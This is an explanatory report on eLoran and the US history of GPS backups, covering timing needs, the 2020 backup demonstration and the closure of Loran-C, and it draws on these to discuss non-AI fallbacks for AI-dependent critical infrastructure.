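# eLoran as a precedent for keeping non-AI fallbacks in critical infrastructure

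## GPS, Loran and the question for AI-dependent infrastructure

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of satellites owned by the United States government and operated by the US Space Force. They broadcast radio signals, free to users, from which a receiver works out its position and the exact time. The armed forces developed GPS in the 1970s for their own use. President Reagan opened it to civil aviation in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, and later presidents widened civilian access. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Communications and Technology Hearing on June 4, 2026* (2026), a staff briefing for members of Congress, the system reached full operation in April 1995, had 32 satellites by April 2026 against a minimum of 24, and costs taxpayers about $2 billion a year.

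GPS supplies positioning, navigation and timing, which engineers abbreviate as PNT. Most people know the first two from phone maps. Timing is less familiar, but much of the argument about backups depends on it.

### Why phone networks, grids and banks need GPS time

Each GPS satellite carries several atomic clocks. A receiver uses the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock, so every position fix also gives the correct time. According to *Timing*, a page on the US government's GPS website, users can get the time to within 100 billionths of a second without owning an atomic clock.

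Phone companies use GPS time to synchronize their base stations, so that handsets can share a limited band of radio frequencies. They also need it to pass a moving caller from one tower to the next, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Power companies put GPS clocks in plants and substations. When a line breaks, the disturbance travels along the wires at close to the speed of light, and engineers can locate the break by comparing when the disturbance reaches two points. If the two clocks disagree by a millionth of a second, the calculated location is off by roughly 150 metres. Banks use GPS to set the clocks that timestamp their transactions, so that records made in different places agree.

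These services are part of critical infrastructure, meaning services whose loss would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, communications, finance, health and transport. Executive Order 13905, issued in 2020 on the use of positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety (quoted by Nathan DiPillo, an infrastructure analyst in California's emergency services office).

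Many infrastructure systems need clocks that agree to within a microsecond (a millionth of a second) or better, according to *GPS Vulnerabilities for Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a fact sheet from the US Department of Homeland Security. The *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020), from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), concludes that a timing precision somewhere between 65 and 240 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) meets every need in critical infrastructure. CISA could not find a common figure for position and navigation, because users' needs differ so much that no single system, including GPS, meets them all.

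### A single point of failure

Officials often call GPS a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that relies on it. A presidential commission warned of "single point failure" in 1997, mainly with air traffic in mind. DiPillo reports that Caitlin Durkovich of the National Security Council used the phrase before a government advisory board in December 2021.

In his 2010 article *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, the British engineer Martyn Thomas described how ambulance dispatchers, harbour pilots and stock traders each adopted satellite signals for their own good reasons. Together they created what he called an "accidental system", in which otherwise unrelated services share one component and nobody oversees the whole.

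The signal is also easy to attack. Jamming drowns it out, while spoofing imitates it so that receivers report a false position or time. Pallone (2026), in *Pallone Opening Remarks at U.S. Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Technology Hearing*, accused Russia and China of increasingly doing both. But outages can happen without an attack. On April 6, 2019, a $500 million radio system that served New York City's government crashed and stayed offline for days, and airlines cancelled dozens of international flights. CISA traced both to the same mistake in configuring GPS receivers.

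The phrase is an overstatement if it means that everything stops when GPS does. Phone and power companies also run their own clocks and get time from the internet, according to NIST, and CISA lists several other sources of positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) already on the market. In *Summary of Testimony of Lisa Dyer, Executive Director, GPS Innovation Alliance* (2026), Dyer told Congress on behalf of the industry's trade association that GPS has not had a system-wide outage since 1995.

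That is a good record, but if the chance of such an outage were the same every year, 31 years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of nearly one in ten per year. Dyer's count would also exclude the New York failure, because the fault was in the receivers. It seems fairest to call GPS a single point of failure for operators who have installed no alternative. Many of them may not realize they rely on GPS alone, since CISA warns that the use of PNT is often hidden inside other equipment.

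### Loran-C and eLoran

Loran-C was a ground-based, low-frequency radio navigation system that the US Coast Guard ran until 2010. Mariners and aviators relied on it for many years. eLoran (enhanced Loran) is a modernized version with better timing, better accuracy and a data channel. Engineers proposed it as a backup to GPS because its signal is far stronger and does not come from space. According to MarineLink's *DHS Adopts National Backup System to GPS* (2008), published when the US government adopted the idea, eLoran would also reach places GPS cannot, such as dense high-rise districts and some underground areas.

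The Department of Homeland Security chose eLoran as the national backup for GPS in February 2008, but in February 2010 the Coast Guard began shutting down Loran-C, the older, independent system, instead of keeping it in reserve. Nothing has replaced it. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, the official legislative history, also records a 2018 law that orders the Secretary of Transportation to provide a land-based timing backup, "subject to the availability of appropriations". In June 2026 the House committee's staff wrote that the country "currently lacks a backup or alternative to GPS".

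Proposals for a GPS backup in the United States were still unresolved at the end of 2026. *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue Review* (Keith, 2026) describes NextNav's plan for a ground-based backup still before the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves. In *GPS Backup at Home* (RNTF, 2026), Dana Goward of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an advocacy group, was still calling for a national system in December. Goward quotes an October remark by a Pentagon official about "deploying ground-based GPS" under a plan to harden domestic bases, but had no further details.

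The staff's wording needs qualifying, because the United States lacks a backup that serves everybody, but some sectors have their own. CISA notes that the Federal Aviation Administration keeps enough other equipment to run the national airspace safely, at reduced capacity, when GPS is unavailable. Outside the United States, Loran services still cover China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia, and the United Kingdom is leading a return to eLoran in the west, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users*.

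### Fallbacks, redundancy and diversity

A fallback channel is a second way of delivering a service when the main one fails or cannot be trusted. An operator can add either a second copy of the main system (redundancy) or a system that works on a different principle (diversity).

A hospital with two cables to the electricity grid keeps its power if a digger cuts one of them, but loses it if the whole grid fails. A hospital with one cable and a diesel generator can keep its operating theatres lit during a grid failure because the generator runs on fuel in a tank.

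As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each cable fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the other. Both will be down together on one day in a million. But if the grid behind them fails on one day in two thousand, the hospital will lose power about that often, and a third or fourth cable would barely help. Adding a generator that fails to start one time in fifty reduces this to about one day in a hundred thousand. A mediocre fallback of a different kind helps far more here than another excellent copy. This calculation assumes that whatever stops the grid doesn't also stop the generator, which would be false if a flood reached both the substation and the hospital basement. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables both the main channel and its fallback.

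Thomas applied the same reasoning to satellites. Europe's Galileo and Russia's GLONASS do much the same job as GPS, and many receivers use several constellations at once, which gives them redundancy. But a jammer or solar storm that disrupts GPS could disrupt the others too, so Thomas wanted important services to have a backup such as local atomic clocks or transmitters on land.

Dyer instead favors new satellites in lower orbits and on other frequencies, which she says would serve the whole world. She argues that ground systems have limited reach and that fires and hurricanes can knock them down. Companies building such satellites belong to her association, so her view calls for some caution. She is right that diversity comes in degrees, and a different frequency does counter a jammer tuned to the GPS band, but the backup would still be in space. In February 2022 a geomagnetic storm destroyed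 at least 40 of 49 Starlink satellites within days of their launch, an episode DiPillo mentions. Whether two channels are different enough depends on which failure the operator wants to guard against.

### The question for AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks, as already in use in healthcare, research and education. It also calls the technology's abilities "jagged", because a system may do hard tasks well and fail at easier ones. Suppose a utility comes to rely on such a system to balance its grid, a hospital network to decide which patients a doctor sees first, or a payment company to choose which transfers to block. Should each of them keep a way to run without any AI?

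A service is AI-dependent if it cannot deliver its minimum acceptable output without its AI system. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters is not AI-dependent while its clerks can still write them, but it may become so as clerks leave and nobody replaces them. This can happen without any manager deciding on it, just as nobody decided to create Thomas's accidental system. A non-AI fallback is a fallback channel that uses people, fixed rules or conventional control equipment, and no machine-learning model.

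People can think an AI system is better than the one it replaced and still want to keep a non-AI fallback. GPS is more accurate than Loran-C was, and nobody in the eLoran debate proposes giving up GPS.

A second AI model from another company is the obvious cheaper option. Like adding Galileo to GPS, it might provide redundancy without much diversity. It would protect against an outage at one supplier, but only weakly against mistakes that both models make. A human team or a fixed rule is closer to eLoran because it reaches its answer by a different method.

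The comparison with eLoran is imperfect because users of AI do not all need the same thing. Every user of a timing backup wants the correct time, so CISA could write a single specification for it. AI systems decide, predict and draft, and the minimum acceptable output of a power grid has little in common with that of an emergency ward. In this respect AI resembles positioning and navigation, for which CISA concluded that backups must be specific to each application. A single national fallback modeled on eLoran is therefore unlikely to make sense for AI, and each service would need its own.

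### What a precedent can offer

The eLoran case could inform that question as proof that a method works, an institutional model to copy, or a warning. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

To prove that fallbacks work, the eLoran case would have to show that a service can continue by a second method when the first is gone. Loran's long service and its survival in Asia are evidence that the radio part is feasible. But CISA points out that a backup signal reduces the risk only if people adopt it, and it expects few to pay for one while GPS is free. The equivalent proof for AI would be a hospital or control room that had worked through a shift with the AI switched off, which no radio test can provide.

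An institutional model would settle who decides that a fallback must exist, who pays for it, and who has to connect to it. The United States has some of this on paper, notably in the 2018 law, but CISA took a competing view of who is responsible in 2020, when it recommended that users deal with temporary GPS outages themselves. The aviation authority, which keeps its own fallback, and the countries that run Loran today are better examples of a working arrangement to copy.

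The American record best supports the warning, which doesn't require a working system. The lesson depends on why the United States gave up Loran. If GPS had made Loran pointless, closing it was a reasonable saving, and three decades without a system-wide GPS outage support the decision. CISA's findings suggest a more troubling explanation. Where infrastructure would stop without GPS, the agency blames cost, efficiency, poor information and the lack of a federal mandate, "not … a lack of available options". Those pressures also apply to AI. A utility or hospital that adopts AI this year will usually still have the staff and procedures it used last year, much as the United States still had its Loran transmitters in 2009.

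## How eLoran works and how its failures differ from those of GPS

eLoran and GPS share one principle: a receiver times radio signals from transmitters whose locations it knows. They share little else. The two signals differ in frequency, strength and route, and these differences determine which events would stop one system and leave the other running.

### From pulse to position

An eLoran station sends short radio pulses from a tall steel tower, at frequencies between 90 and 110 kilohertz (thousands of cycles per second). Atomic clocks at the stations keep the pulses on a common schedule. At 100 kilohertz, radio waves are 3 kilometres long. Waves of this length travel along the Earth's surface as a "ground wave", following its curve far beyond the horizon. Stations can therefore be up to 1,000 kilometres apart, according to *Complementary PNT and GPS Backup Technologies Demonstration Report*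 (Hansen, Mackey and colleagues, 2021), the US Department of Transportation's account of its 2020 field tests.

Some of the signal's energy goes upward, bounces off the ionosphere (an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere) and comes back down. This skywave travels farther than the ground wave, by an amount that changes between day and night, so it would distort the timing measurement. The receiver avoids it by timing a fixed point on the rising edge of each pulse, roughly 30 microseconds in, before the skywave normally arrives.

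The receiver then turns time into distance by multiplying by the speed of light:

300,000 kilometres per second × 10 microseconds = 3 kilometres

Suppose two towers send a pulse at the same instant, and a ship receives the pulse from tower A 10 microseconds before the pulse from tower B. The ship must be about 3 kilometres closer to A than to B. Many places satisfy that condition, and on a chart they form a curve called a hyperbola. A third tower gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross. (Real stations take turns to transmit, and the receiver subtracts the known delays.)

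Loran-C navigators worked from the differences between signals' arrival times, while an eLoran receiver uses each arrival time separately. The receiver needs at least three towers because it has to find three unknowns: its latitude, its longitude and the error of its own clock.

A receiver that only has to keep time, such as one on a phone mast, needs just one tower. The mast doesn't move, so its distance from the tower is known in advance. If the distance is 300 kilometres, the pulse takes about 1,000 microseconds to arrive, and the receiver subtracts that delay to get the correct time.

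The main addition in eLoran is a slow data channel on the same signal. Stations use it to send corrections that improve accuracy, and messages about whether the signal is fit to use.

### Why the ground causes errors

The arithmetic above assumes that the pulse moves at a constant speed, but the surface it travels over slows it down. Seawater conducts electricity well and delays the pulse only slightly, while dry soil, rock and ice conduct poorly, so the pulse sinks into them and lags. Engineers call the extra delay over land the additional secondary factor, or ASF. Each microsecond of ASF that a receiver ignores makes its calculated distance to the tower 300 metres too long.

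This delay is Loran's main source of error, according to *Effect of Outlier Removal from Temporal ASF Corrections on Multichain Loran Positioning* (2020), which describes the usual two-part remedy. Surveyors first use a receiver to measure the delay at places whose true position they know, and record it on a map. Because the delay also varies over time, a reference station at a fixed point measures the current change and sends a correction to nearby receivers.

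Mapping has been known to improve accuracy since the 1950s. In American tests, Cytac, the system that became Loran-C, was accurate to about 100 yards without corrections and about 10 yards with them.

More recent measurements come from South Korea, which built an eLoran testbed in the northwest of the country after a series of high-power GPS jamming incidents. The testbed began operating in June 2021. *First Demonstration of the Korean eLoran Accuracy in a Narrow Waterway* (2021) reports that the system met its accuracy requirement in the first tests at sea, with 95 percent of measured positions within 20 metres of the true position. High accuracy was harder to achieve in narrow channels, and the Korean team developed new ways of drawing the delay maps for them.

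Yu and Son (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of eLoran Spatial ASF Corrections Based on Measured ASF Map*, tested how local the corrections have to be. Using delay maps measured in Korea, they simulated receivers with no correction, with the true delay at each spot, and with a single reference station's value applied to the whole area. The local values gave the lowest errors throughout. The single station's value helped nearby, but it helped less farther away and where the delay changed sharply from place to place. Because the positioning was simulated, the results support using local maps but don't show what accuracy a ship would get today.

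To use eLoran as an accurate fallback, a country has to do the surveying before the emergency. Without it, the country could switch on its towers during a GPS outage and get a usable signal, but not one accurate to 20 metres. Full accuracy also requires reference stations no more than about 50 kilometres apart, according to Hansen and colleagues. Covering the contiguous United States on a square grid would take roughly 3,000 stations, so any realistic plan would limit them to harbours and other places that need the accuracy.

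### GPS and eLoran compared

| | GPS | eLoran |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 1,575 megahertz for the main civil signal | 90 to 110 kilohertz |
| Received power | Very weak | About 3 million times stronger, according to vendors |
| Transmitters | Satellites about 20,200 kilometres up | Towers on land |
| Coverage | Worldwide, mainly outdoors | Regional, including the inside of many buildings |
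| Position accuracy | About 5 metres without extra equipment | About 20 metres at sea with delay maps, worse without |
| Time accuracy | Within 40 nanoseconds, 95 percent of the time | Stable to about 100 nanoseconds over three days in the 2020 tests |
| Altitude | Yes | No |

eLoran cannot measure altitude because its towers are all close to the horizon. If an aircraft 300 kilometres from a tower climbs by one kilometre, its distance from the tower grows by less than 2 metres, far too little for the receiver to notice. GPS satellites are spread across the sky, so a change in height alters the distance to those overhead almost metre for metre.

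eLoran would therefore be a less accurate replacement for GPS positioning. CISA compared vendors' accuracy figures with six examples of what users need, from farm machinery to ships at sea. eLoran met only the least demanding requirement, open-water navigation, which tolerates errors of more than 20 metres. The case for using eLoran as a backup for timing is stronger.

### What makes each system fail

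| Cause | GPS | eLoran |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A small, cheap device can block it over a wide area | Keeps working unless the jammer is very powerful or very close |
| Spoofing | Equipment costing about $200 can deceive a basic receiver | Hard to deceive from a distance, easier from close by |
| Solar storm | Accuracy falls and receivers may lose the signal | The ground wave continues, but skywave interference may grow and towers may lose mains power |
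| Loss of the satellites | Stops | Continues if its clocks do not depend on GPS |
| Attack on the towers | Continues | Positioning stops where fewer than three towers remain in range |
| Receiver in a deep basement | Stops | Stops |

GPS signals are easy to drown out because they are weak. According to the descriptions of the two eLoran products in the 2020 tests, eLoran's signal is 65 decibels stronger than that of GPS, or about 3 million times as powerful. In open space a jammer's power falls with the square of the distance, so a device that could block GPS out to 10 kilometres would block a signal 3 million times as powerful out to only about 6 metres. This comparison exaggerates eLoran's advantage, because natural radio noise, much of it from lightning, is far stronger at 100 kilohertz than at GPS frequencies.

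eLoran's longer wavelength also makes it harder to jam than GPS. An efficient antenna is about a quarter of a wavelength long, which is 5 centimetres for GPS and 750 metres for eLoran. A GPS jammer can therefore fit in a pocket, while an effective long-range eLoran jammer would need a mast, a large power supply and a site where both could be hidden.

Spoofing GPS used to take expert skill. Hansen and colleagues write that anyone can now buy a software-controlled radio for about $200 and load it with free GPS simulation software. They also report that in 2017, more than 20 ships in the Black Sea gave their positions as an inland airport, probably because of a large spoofing attack.

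The entry for one vendor, Hellen Systems, calls eLoran "nearly impossible to jam or spoof". The entry for the other, UrsaNav, is almost identical but adds "from a distance". This qualification matters because an attacker with a transmitter beside the receiver's antenna doesn't need to match a distant tower's full power. The government team tested neither jamming nor spoofing, so the claim rests on physics and the vendors' statements.

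In a solar storm, a signal's route matters more than its strength. Signals from GPS and every other satellite system must cross the ionosphere, where a storm makes their delay unpredictable. eLoran's ground wave stays below the ionosphere, but a strong storm can lower the layer that reflects the skywave, so the skywave arrives earlier and reduces the receiver's 30-microsecond margin. If a storm were severe enough to bring down the electricity grid, the eLoran towers would run on their generators until the fuel ran out.

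If the GPS satellites were lost, eLoran would keep working, provided that its stations did not take their time from GPS. An attack on the eLoran towers could disable eLoran but would leave GPS working. GPS satellites are hard to reach, whereas an eLoran tower is conspicuous and fixed in place. The one used in the 2020 tests is 625 feet (190 metres) tall. A ship that receives signals from only three towers can no longer determine its position if one of them fails, but a phone mast that uses eLoran for time needs only one tower in range.

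eLoran is therefore a diverse backup against jamming and satellite loss, and probably a good one against spoofing and solar storms, though the evidence there is thinner. It adds nothing for equipment deep underground.

### The timing that infrastructure needs

CISA listed the strictest timing requirement in each sector, drawing on several studies. 4G phone networks and FirstNet, the national network for emergency services, need their clocks to agree to within 1.5 microseconds. Phasor measurement units, which record the voltage wave at different points on the grid at the same instant, need theirs to agree to within 1 microsecond. On a 60-hertz grid, an error of that size shifts the measured wave by about a fiftieth of a degree. Financial firms need to time their records to within 50 microseconds.

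Not all of these numbers mark the point at which a service breaks. The financial figure is a regulatory requirement. When CISA wrote in 2020, utilities were not using the 1-microsecond measurements to operate the grid, and the agency expected the grid to keep running without GPS, though less efficiently. Phone networks have the firmest need, and it is becoming stricter. CISA expected 5G to require about 240 nanoseconds, roughly six times tighter than 4G.

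eLoran meets all of these requirements on paper, including the one for 5G. That judgement comes from what vendors told the Department of Homeland Security in December 2018, and CISA warned that the government had not validated their figures. The requirements themselves have better support than the claim that eLoran satisfies them.

### The March 2020 demonstration

The government made its own measurements 15 months later. In the defense authorization act for 2018, Congress ordered a demonstration of technologies that could back up GPS and provided $10 million. The Department of Transportation chose 11 vendors and paid them about $2.5 million in total. Each product had to work without satellite navigation signals and be at least a prototype its makers had proved outside the laboratory.

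Five vendors, including Hellen Systems and UrsaNav with eLoran, set up at Joint Base Cape Cod in Massachusetts. The other six went to NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. The vendors could choose the scenarios that made their products look best.

The eLoran signal came from a single tower at a former Coast Guard station in Wildwood, New Jersey, nearly 500 kilometres from the Massachusetts site. One tower can't provide a position, so the two companies demonstrated timing only. The Department of Homeland Security had left eLoran out of its own demonstration in December 2018 because the region had too few transmitters to show positioning.

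In the longest test, receivers ran indoors for 72 hours. Each produced one electrical pulse per second, and the team measured the pulses' timing error against an atomic clock. A second test ran for an hour in a basement. The table gives the error, in nanoseconds, that 95 percent of readings stayed within.

| Technology | 72 hours indoors | One hour in a basement |
|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre (OPNT, Seven Solutions) | 0.1 to 1.9 | Did not take part |
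| Local radio network (PhasorLab) | 9 | Did not take part |
| City radio beacons (NextNav) | 22 | 36 |
| Low-orbit satellites (Satelles) | 75 to 244, depending on the receiver | 460 |
| eLoran (UrsaNav) | 95 | No valid signal |
| eLoran (Hellen Systems) | 114 | No valid signal |

The fibre systems and PhasorLab got their time directly from the government's reference clock, which made their task easier. Hellen did not apply its reference station's corrections during the run, and Hansen and colleagues think applying them could have improved its result.

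Over the three days, the largest single error was 215 nanoseconds for Hellen and 171 for UrsaNav. Both are well within the 1.5 microseconds that 4G needs and within the 240 nanoseconds expected for 5G. But the strict end of CISA's range for the precision that would serve every sector is 65 nanoseconds, which neither company achieved over the three days.

These figures measure stability rather than accuracy. Before calculating them, the team removed the drift of its own clocks and subtracted each receiver's starting error, so a receiver that was steadily wrong by two microseconds would have scored very well. Hansen and colleagues defend the method by arguing that operators would similarly calibrate a fixed timing receiver once, at installation. That is reasonable for a phone mast, as long as the operator calibrates the receiver while GPS or another trusted source of time is still available.

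The same subtraction weakens another test, designed specifically for eLoran. The team placed receivers about 15, 30 and 60 miles from the companies' reference stations to see how the corrections held up with distance. Over an hour at each place, 95 percent of readings stayed within 10 nanoseconds for Hellen and 38 for UrsaNav, and UrsaNav did best at the farthest point. These results are weak evidence that a few reference stations would be enough, because the error that Yu and Son found growing with distance is mostly a fixed local delay, and subtracting the starting error at each place would have removed it. The route also made the test easier, since on a map the line from Wildwood to Cape Cod runs almost entirely over the sea, where the ground wave travels best.

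UrsaNav's receiver worked at three indoor points, with 95 percent of readings within 41 to 75 nanoseconds. But neither company's receiver picked up a valid signal in the basement, despite the early promise of reception underground. The test covered only one basement and one distant tower, so a closer or more powerful transmitter might have done better. Operators with equipment below ground would still be unwise to count on eLoran without a test on site or an antenna higher up in the building.

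Government experts then scored every product on 14 measures, including accuracy, coverage, technical readiness, deployment effort and security. They also scored GPS, as the White House science office had suggested. eLoran scored highest for the area it could cover with few transmitters, and it received full marks for operating in protected radio frequencies. The experts considered both companies' systems ready or nearly ready for operational use.

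The team gave both eLoran products and GPS its lowest resilience grade, "fail-hard", which it applied to systems that give undefined or uninterpretable output when conditions go wrong. NextNav's and Satelles's timing products did better because they indicated a loss of service, so users knew to switch to another source. An operator who backed up GPS with the eLoran equipment of 2020 would therefore have had two systems that fail for different reasons but are equally poor at indicating a failure. The grade applies to the equipment as demonstrated, and designers could use eLoran's data channel to add warnings.

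Hansen and colleagues concluded that the best strategy was to "pursue multiple technologies" rather than recommend a single replacement for GPS. The measurements support this conclusion. Fibre kept the most accurate time by far, but it serves only fixed sites that have a cable. NextNav was the only vendor to perform in every scenario open to it, including the basement, but the experts rated the effort of deploying its beacons for timing as high, compared with medium for eLoran. Satelles needed little new equipment on the ground, but its signals come from space, as GPS signals do.

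The experts also estimated that fibre, NextNav's timing service and Satelles could each be running in under two years. They expected eLoran to take more than five, although the United States had run a national network of Loran towers until ten years earlier.

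## How the United States chose, shut down and has not replaced its GPS backup

The government switched those towers off in 2010, partway through upgrading them to eLoran. Congress had put $159 million into the upgrade between fiscal 1997 and 2006, and the work was about 70 percent complete by mid-2009, according to Inside GNSS's *U.S. Congress Working on 2010 Appropriations for Loran-C and eLoran*, a news report from that summer. The country ended up without a backup for GPS through narrow decisions, mostly about one year's budget or one agency's duties. No president or Congress decided that it should do without one.

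### The choice of eLoran

The commission that warned about GPS in 1997 was studying threats to critical infrastructure in general. In 2001 the Volpe Center, a research arm of the Department of Transportation, looked at GPS more closely and concluded that it needed a backup. According to Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS*, the center found that the ionosphere, tall buildings and stray signals from other radio equipment could disrupt GPS by accident. It also warned of jamming and of attacks on the ground stations that control the satellites.

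In December 2004 President George W. Bush signed NSPD-39, a directive on satellite navigation that told the Department of Transportation to develop a backup for GPS in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The directive also made Transportation the lead civil agency for positioning, navigation and timing (PNT), according to the department's *National Timing Resilience and Security Act Roadmap to Implementation* (2021). But only Congress could fund the work. The Pentagon owned GPS, and Transportation had lost the Loran transmitters in 2003, when the Coast Guard, which ran them, moved to the new DHS.

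The Department of Transportation then commissioned an independent review. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the government, assembled the team, and Brad Parkinson, the first manager of the GPS program, chaired it. In December 2006 the team unanimously recommended that the government finish eLoran and keep it as the national backup for at least 20 years, calling it "the only cost-effective backup for national needs".

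The team also argued that eLoran would cost almost nothing extra. Finishing the upgrade would take $20 million a year for five to eight years, or $100 million to $160 million in total, on top of the $37 million a year that Loran already cost to run. Dismantling the network instead would cost about $146 million, which is similar to the cost of the upgrade. This comparison slightly understates eLoran's cost, because the government would still have to dismantle the stations one day.

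Parkinson's involvement gives the recommendation weight, because he had built GPS and had no obvious reason to promote Loran. The claim that only eLoran could back up GPS is now less convincing, because optical fibre, city radio beacons and low-orbit satellites all supplied accurate time without GPS in the 2020 tests.

The Bush administration accepted the team's report and relied on it when DHS adopted eLoran as the national GPS backup in February 2008, but no summary of the findings came out until May 2009, after Bush had left office. Adopting eLoran also overrode a decision by the Coast Guard, the DHS agency that operated Loran, to end the program in 2008.

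The choice of eLoran as the GPS backup still stood in January 2009, when the departments of Defense, Transportation and Homeland Security published their joint plan for radio navigation. In the plan, the Department of Transportation recognized Loran's importance as a backup for infrastructure that needs precise time.

### The saving that closed Loran

Four months later, President Obama's first budget, for fiscal 2010, included no money for Loran. At a press conference on May 7, he said GPS had eclipsed it. DHS expected closure to save $36 million in the first year and $190 million over five years. DHS spokesman Larry Orluskie told Nextgov that Loran-C was "antiquated" and that only a small part of the population used it. By then the Coast Guard had fitted 19 of the 24 stations with modern electronics for eLoran.

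The network cost $37 million a year to run, or $185 million over five years. The promised saving is close to that full amount and seems to leave out the cost of closing the network. The independent team's estimates allow a fuller comparison.

| Choice | Cost over the first five years |
|---|---|
| Close and dismantle Loran | $146 million |
| Keep Loran-C as it was | 5 × $37 million = $185 million |
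| Finish and run eLoran | 5 × ($37 million + $20 million) = $285 million |

On these figures, closure would have saved $39 million compared with leaving Loran-C alone and $139 million compared with finishing eLoran, if the government dismantled the stations within the five years. The savings would have grown after that, because dismantling is a one-time expense and operating costs recur every year. Closure would therefore have saved less than the budget implied, and saved it later. Even at $57 million a year, eLoran would have cost less than 3 percent of what taxpayers now spend on GPS.

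Orluskie's description fitted Loran-C but not eLoran, which DHS had chosen 15 months earlier. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, whose members included all the US phone carriers, regarded eLoran as the only system that could supply the timing their networks needed if GPS failed.

Congress was divided over Loran's future. In June 2009 the House voted to give Loran $36 million and to require a plan for eLoran. Its report cited a warning from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that new GPS satellites might not arrive in time to replace old ones. In July the Senate voted for $18 million, enough to run Loran until January 4, 2010, after which the system could be closed if officials certified that closing it was safe. Another Senate bill would have let the Department of Transportation use aviation and other transport funds to repay the Coast Guard for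 the eLoran upgrade. Parkinson told Inside GNSS that he put the chance of Congress approving eLoran at 75 to 80 percent.

The law that Obama signed on October 28, 2009 followed the Senate's approach. It allowed closure once the Commandant of the Coast Guard certified that ending Loran-C would not harm safety at sea, and the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that nobody needed the Loran-C infrastructure as a backup to GPS or for any other federal navigation requirement. The Secretary made that certification on December 29, according to the National Coordination Office for Space-Based PNT's *GPS TRACKER* (2010), a government newsletter.

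That certification is hard to reconcile with the department's own research, because the Secretary ruled out the infrastructure before DHS had settled whether a backup was needed. DHS had said in the spring that it would finish assessing the need for a GPS backup by the end of the summer, and that its first survey had found "wide variances" in what operators had in place. But the U.S. Coast Guard's shutdown notice of January 7, *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), said DHS was still examining whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup for precise time.

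The officials' reasons in the notice are stronger for navigation than for timing. The Department of Transportation had determined that aircraft, ships, trains and road vehicles would have enough other aids if GPS failed. Aviation, for example, still keeps a network of ground beacons. For timing, the U.S. Coast Guard suggested a good local clock with a link to an official time source. Any phone company can buy such a clock, but the survey had just found that operators' preparations varied widely.

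Officials also wrote that DHS did not need Loran-C on the air to finish its study. This was true, but they ignored how much harder closure would make it to adopt eLoran later. In 2009 the country could have had eLoran by completing work on a functioning network, but after closure it would have to start with stations that were off the air and had no staff.

The Coast Guard began ending transmissions around February 8, 2010, at 18 stations in the contiguous states and 6 in Alaska, and planned to end the last of them by October 1. On October 15, Obama signed a law directing DHS to conclude its study of whether the country needed a single backup navigation system. Earlier drafts of the law included provisions on eLoran, but Congress dropped them once it had allowed the shutdown.

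### A law without money

A law signed in December 2014 temporarily barred the Coast Guard from dismantling what remained of the network. In February 2016 another law replaced the ban with guidance on disposing of the sites. It also let the Coast Guard make agreements with companies, universities and other agencies to develop a backup, which might be eLoran, but neither law provided money for one.

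The law of December 2018 went much further by ordering the Secretary of Transportation to establish a land-based timing system. The law passed only after several attempts. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN* lists six earlier bills, introduced from 2015 to 2017, that contributed elements to it. The House also put the law's text into its defense bill for fiscal 2019, but negotiators left it out of the final act.

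The 2018 law gave the Secretary two years to get the system running and called for a design life of 20 years, but it made the project "subject to the availability of appropriations". Congress creates programs in one kind of law and funds them in another, so the Secretary has no duty to build the system without an appropriation, and Congress has not provided one.

The law also required a plan within 180 days, by June 2019. The U.S. Department of Transportation sent its response to Congress in January 2021, a month after the deadline for the system itself, and described it as a roadmap and "not an implementation plan". The department had consulted industry in the meantime. In March 2019, 13 technology vendors agreed that no single system could meet every user's needs when GPS failed. In April, representatives of eight wireless companies acknowledged that GPS was vulnerable but pointed out that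 their own clocks could cover short disruptions. The department found "no clear indication" that network operators would pay a subscription for a backup.

A second report to Congress that month, on the 2020 tests, recommended several technologies instead of one, which made a GPS backup harder to fund. The government had gone from a single system with a known price in 2008 to a list of promising products with no combined price in 2021. The department said it was "premature" to know how to promote the adoption of these products. Executive Order 13905, issued in 2020, had also placed more emphasis on how users manage their own dependence on GPS.

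### Paying with radio spectrum

The next initiative came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has no budget for a backup but controls access to valuable radio frequencies. In March 2025, it opened an inquiry, *Promoting the Development of Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Technologies and Solutions*, to ask how it could encourage companies to develop alternatives. It acknowledged that other agencies have the primary role in protecting and updating GPS.

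The company NextNav wants the FCC to reorganize the 902 to 928 megahertz band to make room for its backup network and a commercial 5G business. Communications Daily's *NextNav's PNT Proposal Is Hotly Contested in Comments to FCC* (2025) quotes NextNav as calling this a "market-driven path forward", unlike systems that would need dedicated federal money. In *US Congress hearing on PNT* (2026), the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for a national backup, values the spectrum at $5 billion.

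Railways, utilities and security companies already use the band and fear interference. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and other opponents estimate that the navigation service needs as little as 5 percent of the 15 megahertz that NextNav wants to reconfigure, according to a news item on longform.social. They regard the rest as a windfall for the company. NextNav could reply that revenue from the rest would pay for the network, which neither Congress nor the phone companies have offered to fund.

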